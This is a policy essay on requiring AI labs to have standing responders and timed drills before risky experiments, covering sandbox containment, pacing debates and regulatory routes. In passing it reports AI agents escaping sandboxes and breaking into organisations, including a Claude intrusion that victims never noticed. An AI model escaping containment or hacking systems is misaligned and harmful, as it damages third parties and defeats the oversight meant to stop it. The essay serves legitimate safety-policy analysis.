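Better containment makes standing responders less valuable, because they reduce harm only after an escape. Suppose a hacking test has a 10 percent chance of an escape that would do $10 million of harm. A response that halves the harm is worth $500,000. If a better sandbox first cuts the chance of escape to 1 percent, the same response is worth only $50,000, which is about what responders for the 1,000-agent test would cost. With good enough containment, standing responders would therefore cost more than the harm they prevent on average.

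It is hard to know whether containment is good enough to make standing emergency response capacity unnecessary. By the 3 ÷ n rule from clinical trials, a laboratory would need about 300 comparable tests without an escape before it could be fairly confident that the chance of one was below 1 percent. The count would start again with each new model. Until somebody can show that a sandbox is reliable against the model being tested, the developer needs both the sandbox and the response capacity.

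Emergency plans can also become a formality, and Biotrial's licence did not protect its volunteers in Rennes. A rule that sets a maximum time for stopping an experiment is harder to satisfy with documents alone, particularly if an outsider chooses when to hold the drill. Amodei has proposed requiring AI companies to admit resident evaluators with roughly an employee's access, who would verify that safety controls "operate as described". Such an evaluator could stage an incident at three in the morning and time the response. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, so this check would not need a new institution, but it would need the company's consent until a law required it.

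A binding rule would burden small evaluators most. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI. More testing will require more testers, and independent testers are a check on the large companies. If only those companies could afford to run a dangerous test, the start condition would protect outsiders from accidents but make it harder for anyone to find out what the models can do.

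The best reply is that the developer supplying the model should bear most of the burden, since it will profit if the product passes. That doesn't help a tester that runs an openly downloadable model on its own machines, because there may be no supplier to call. If that tester still can't afford the requirement by sharing responders or running fewer agents, it would need public funding.

### The cost of delay

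Anthropic recently imposed something very much like a start condition on itself. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

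The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts the median effect at two to three days and suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while the run waits.

These judgements are compatible because Amodei was describing a company's position against its rivals, while Lifland was describing when dangerous capabilities appear. The difference supports making the start condition binding. A company that waits alone may lose ground, but most of that loss disappears if its competitors have to meet the same condition.

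If the effect shrinks in proportion, a one-week wait for a second drill would delay dangerous capabilities by only 8 to 12 hours. This estimate is rough at best, because the condition would also apply to later training and to tests, several experiments might have to wait at once, and nobody has modelled the condition's effect. Delaying a dangerous-capability evaluation could also reduce safety if the developer released the model on schedule without the results, so the rule should require the release to wait for the evaluation.

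An American or European rule would not bind foreign rivals, which is a harder problem. Amodei opposes pausing AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. But he rejects using China as an argument against any precaution, because he thinks the lead is long enough for reasonable ones and the United States has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland thinks that making the most powerful AI safe would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would probably need an international agreement.

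Waiting a few days for responders fits within even the shortest of these estimates, and it protects people whether or not anyone else does the same. Careless tests at a Chinese laboratory do not justify an American one leaving its own agents unwatched.

### Why a start condition is not a pause

Much of the public debate in late 2026 concerned the speed of AI development as a whole. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slower progress so that work on risk prevention could keep up.

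His November essay proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested both lengths in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Researchers would lose little time because they could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, using different milestones, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

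Others think such waits are far too short. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, not just slow down.

A start condition, by contrast, applies to an individual experiment instead of to the whole field, and it sets no minimum wait or limit on capability. A laboratory whose responders have passed their drill and are on duty can begin at once, however powerful its model is. The condition therefore does little about the danger that Häggström attributes to the models themselves, but it is part of the careful work that Amodei says can make the risks very small.

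Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and credibly showed that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But a single laboratory can meet a start condition, and an inspector can check that it has done so without knowing what its competitors are doing.

A start condition could still become a ban in practice. Requiring proof that no agent could ever escape would stop all the experiments, and so would an agency that took months to approve each test. Governments can be very slow. The American overhaul of gain-of-function rules left research suspended for more than a year. To remain a start condition, the rule needs requirements that a competent team can meet and prompt decisions on whether they have been met.

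### Ways to make it bind

The possible routes differ mainly in who can insist on the condition and whether they can do so before any harm occurs.

| Route | Who can insist | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company, and regulators if its public promises are false | Before a run | The company can rewrite it |
| Model-access contract | The developer that supplies the model | Before a run | Does not cover the developer's own experiments |
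| Insurance | The insurer | When the company buys cover | Few past losses from which to set a price |
| Liability | Victims and state attorneys general | After the harm, with some deterrent effect before | Victims may not know who attacked them |
| Legal duty or licence | A government agency | Before a run | In the United States, probably needs new legislation |

#### Company promises

The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety from November 9, contains the most relevant promise. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down the model operations they control, "including during training and internal use", and to clear responsibilities and adequate resources for safety (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). These commitments cover shutdown tools and, more loosely, the people who would use them, but they do not require either to be ready before a run begins.

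The Dutch government's copy of the declaration lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, though early press reports gave six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power. However, one clause commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so an authority that adopted a start condition as a standard could hold them to it.

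The White House accord of September includes some companies missing from the Paris Call, among them Google and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. The audits would be a natural place to check duty rosters and drill results.

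Companies can face legal action over voluntary promises that are false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On October 14 it sent each of them a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A company that advertised round-the-clock responders and had none would be an easy target for such a probe. But the threat of a probe also gives companies a reason to promise less or to make their promises vague. Enforcement against deception therefore works best alongside a rule that sets out what every company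 must provide.

#### Contracts and insurance

Access contracts are the quickest way to bind outside testers. Anthropic already makes a set of practices a condition for testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and it could require a named responder and a recent drill without anyone's permission. This would not bind Anthropic's own experiments or OpenAI's. A cloud provider could write a similar clause into its contracts with developers, but it would be reluctant to lose some of its largest customers, and the clause would not cover companies that own their data centres.

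An insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer had not passed a drill. Insurers do this best when they have many past claims to show how much a precaution reduces losses, but AI experiments have produced only a handful of public incidents. A new model used in several laboratories could also cause many losses at once. Insurance also depends on liability, since a company has little reason to insure against damage it never expects to pay for.

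#### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over how the company developed and tested its models and what it told the public. The complaint accuses OpenAI of working "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). If a court agreed, other developers would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen their own agents escaping.

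The fines look small. The state's Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

**80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000**

That is far less than the $3 million a year that two permanent seats for responders would cost. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The state is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change how OpenAI works. An order to have monitors and responders in place before each dangerous test would amount to a start condition for OpenAI alone.

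The case could well fail. California's public nuisance claim concerns rights shared by a community or a large number of people, and OpenAI can argue that an attack on a few companies does not qualify. OpenAI says that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. It also says that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, which is a fairly good argument for a general rule.

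Liability alone also cannot ensure safety. Amodei makes this point in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, while arguing that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, because "The incentives do not line up." One reason is that a victim cannot sue over an attack it doesn't know about, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into in the 2026 incidents had noticed nothing. Even so, a published start condition would help the courts by giving them a definite standard for judging a developer's care.

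#### Licensing and a legal duty

The federal government has been reluctant to require permission for AI development. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, includes a section providing for voluntary cooperation on the most capable models. The order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. It was issued five weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

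The disclaimer prevents federal agencies from treating that section as a source of licensing power, but it does not stop Congress or a state from passing a law. A start condition also doesn't have to be a licence. Under the confined-space rules, the employer issues its own entry permit after checking that rescuers are available, and the government punishes employers that skip the check. An AI law could similarly have developers certify their own readiness, keep the evidence and face unannounced inspections. That would avoid most of the delay of prior approval and need a smaller agency.

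The same order tells the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That is unlikely to affect a developer whose agents escape by accident, because computer crime laws generally require intent. A duty to prepare would be most useful in these accidental cases.

Amodei's outline for federal legislation goes further than the order. He would require a risk assessment each time a company begins training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and would let the government block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both proposals, but expects disputes over blocking decisions because the science of risk assessment is still immature. Such a law could also make emergency readiness part of the assessment. Readiness is easier to establish than whether a model is too dangerous to train, which may remain a matter of opinion for years.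 A timed drill can show in one night whether the people on duty can stop the model.
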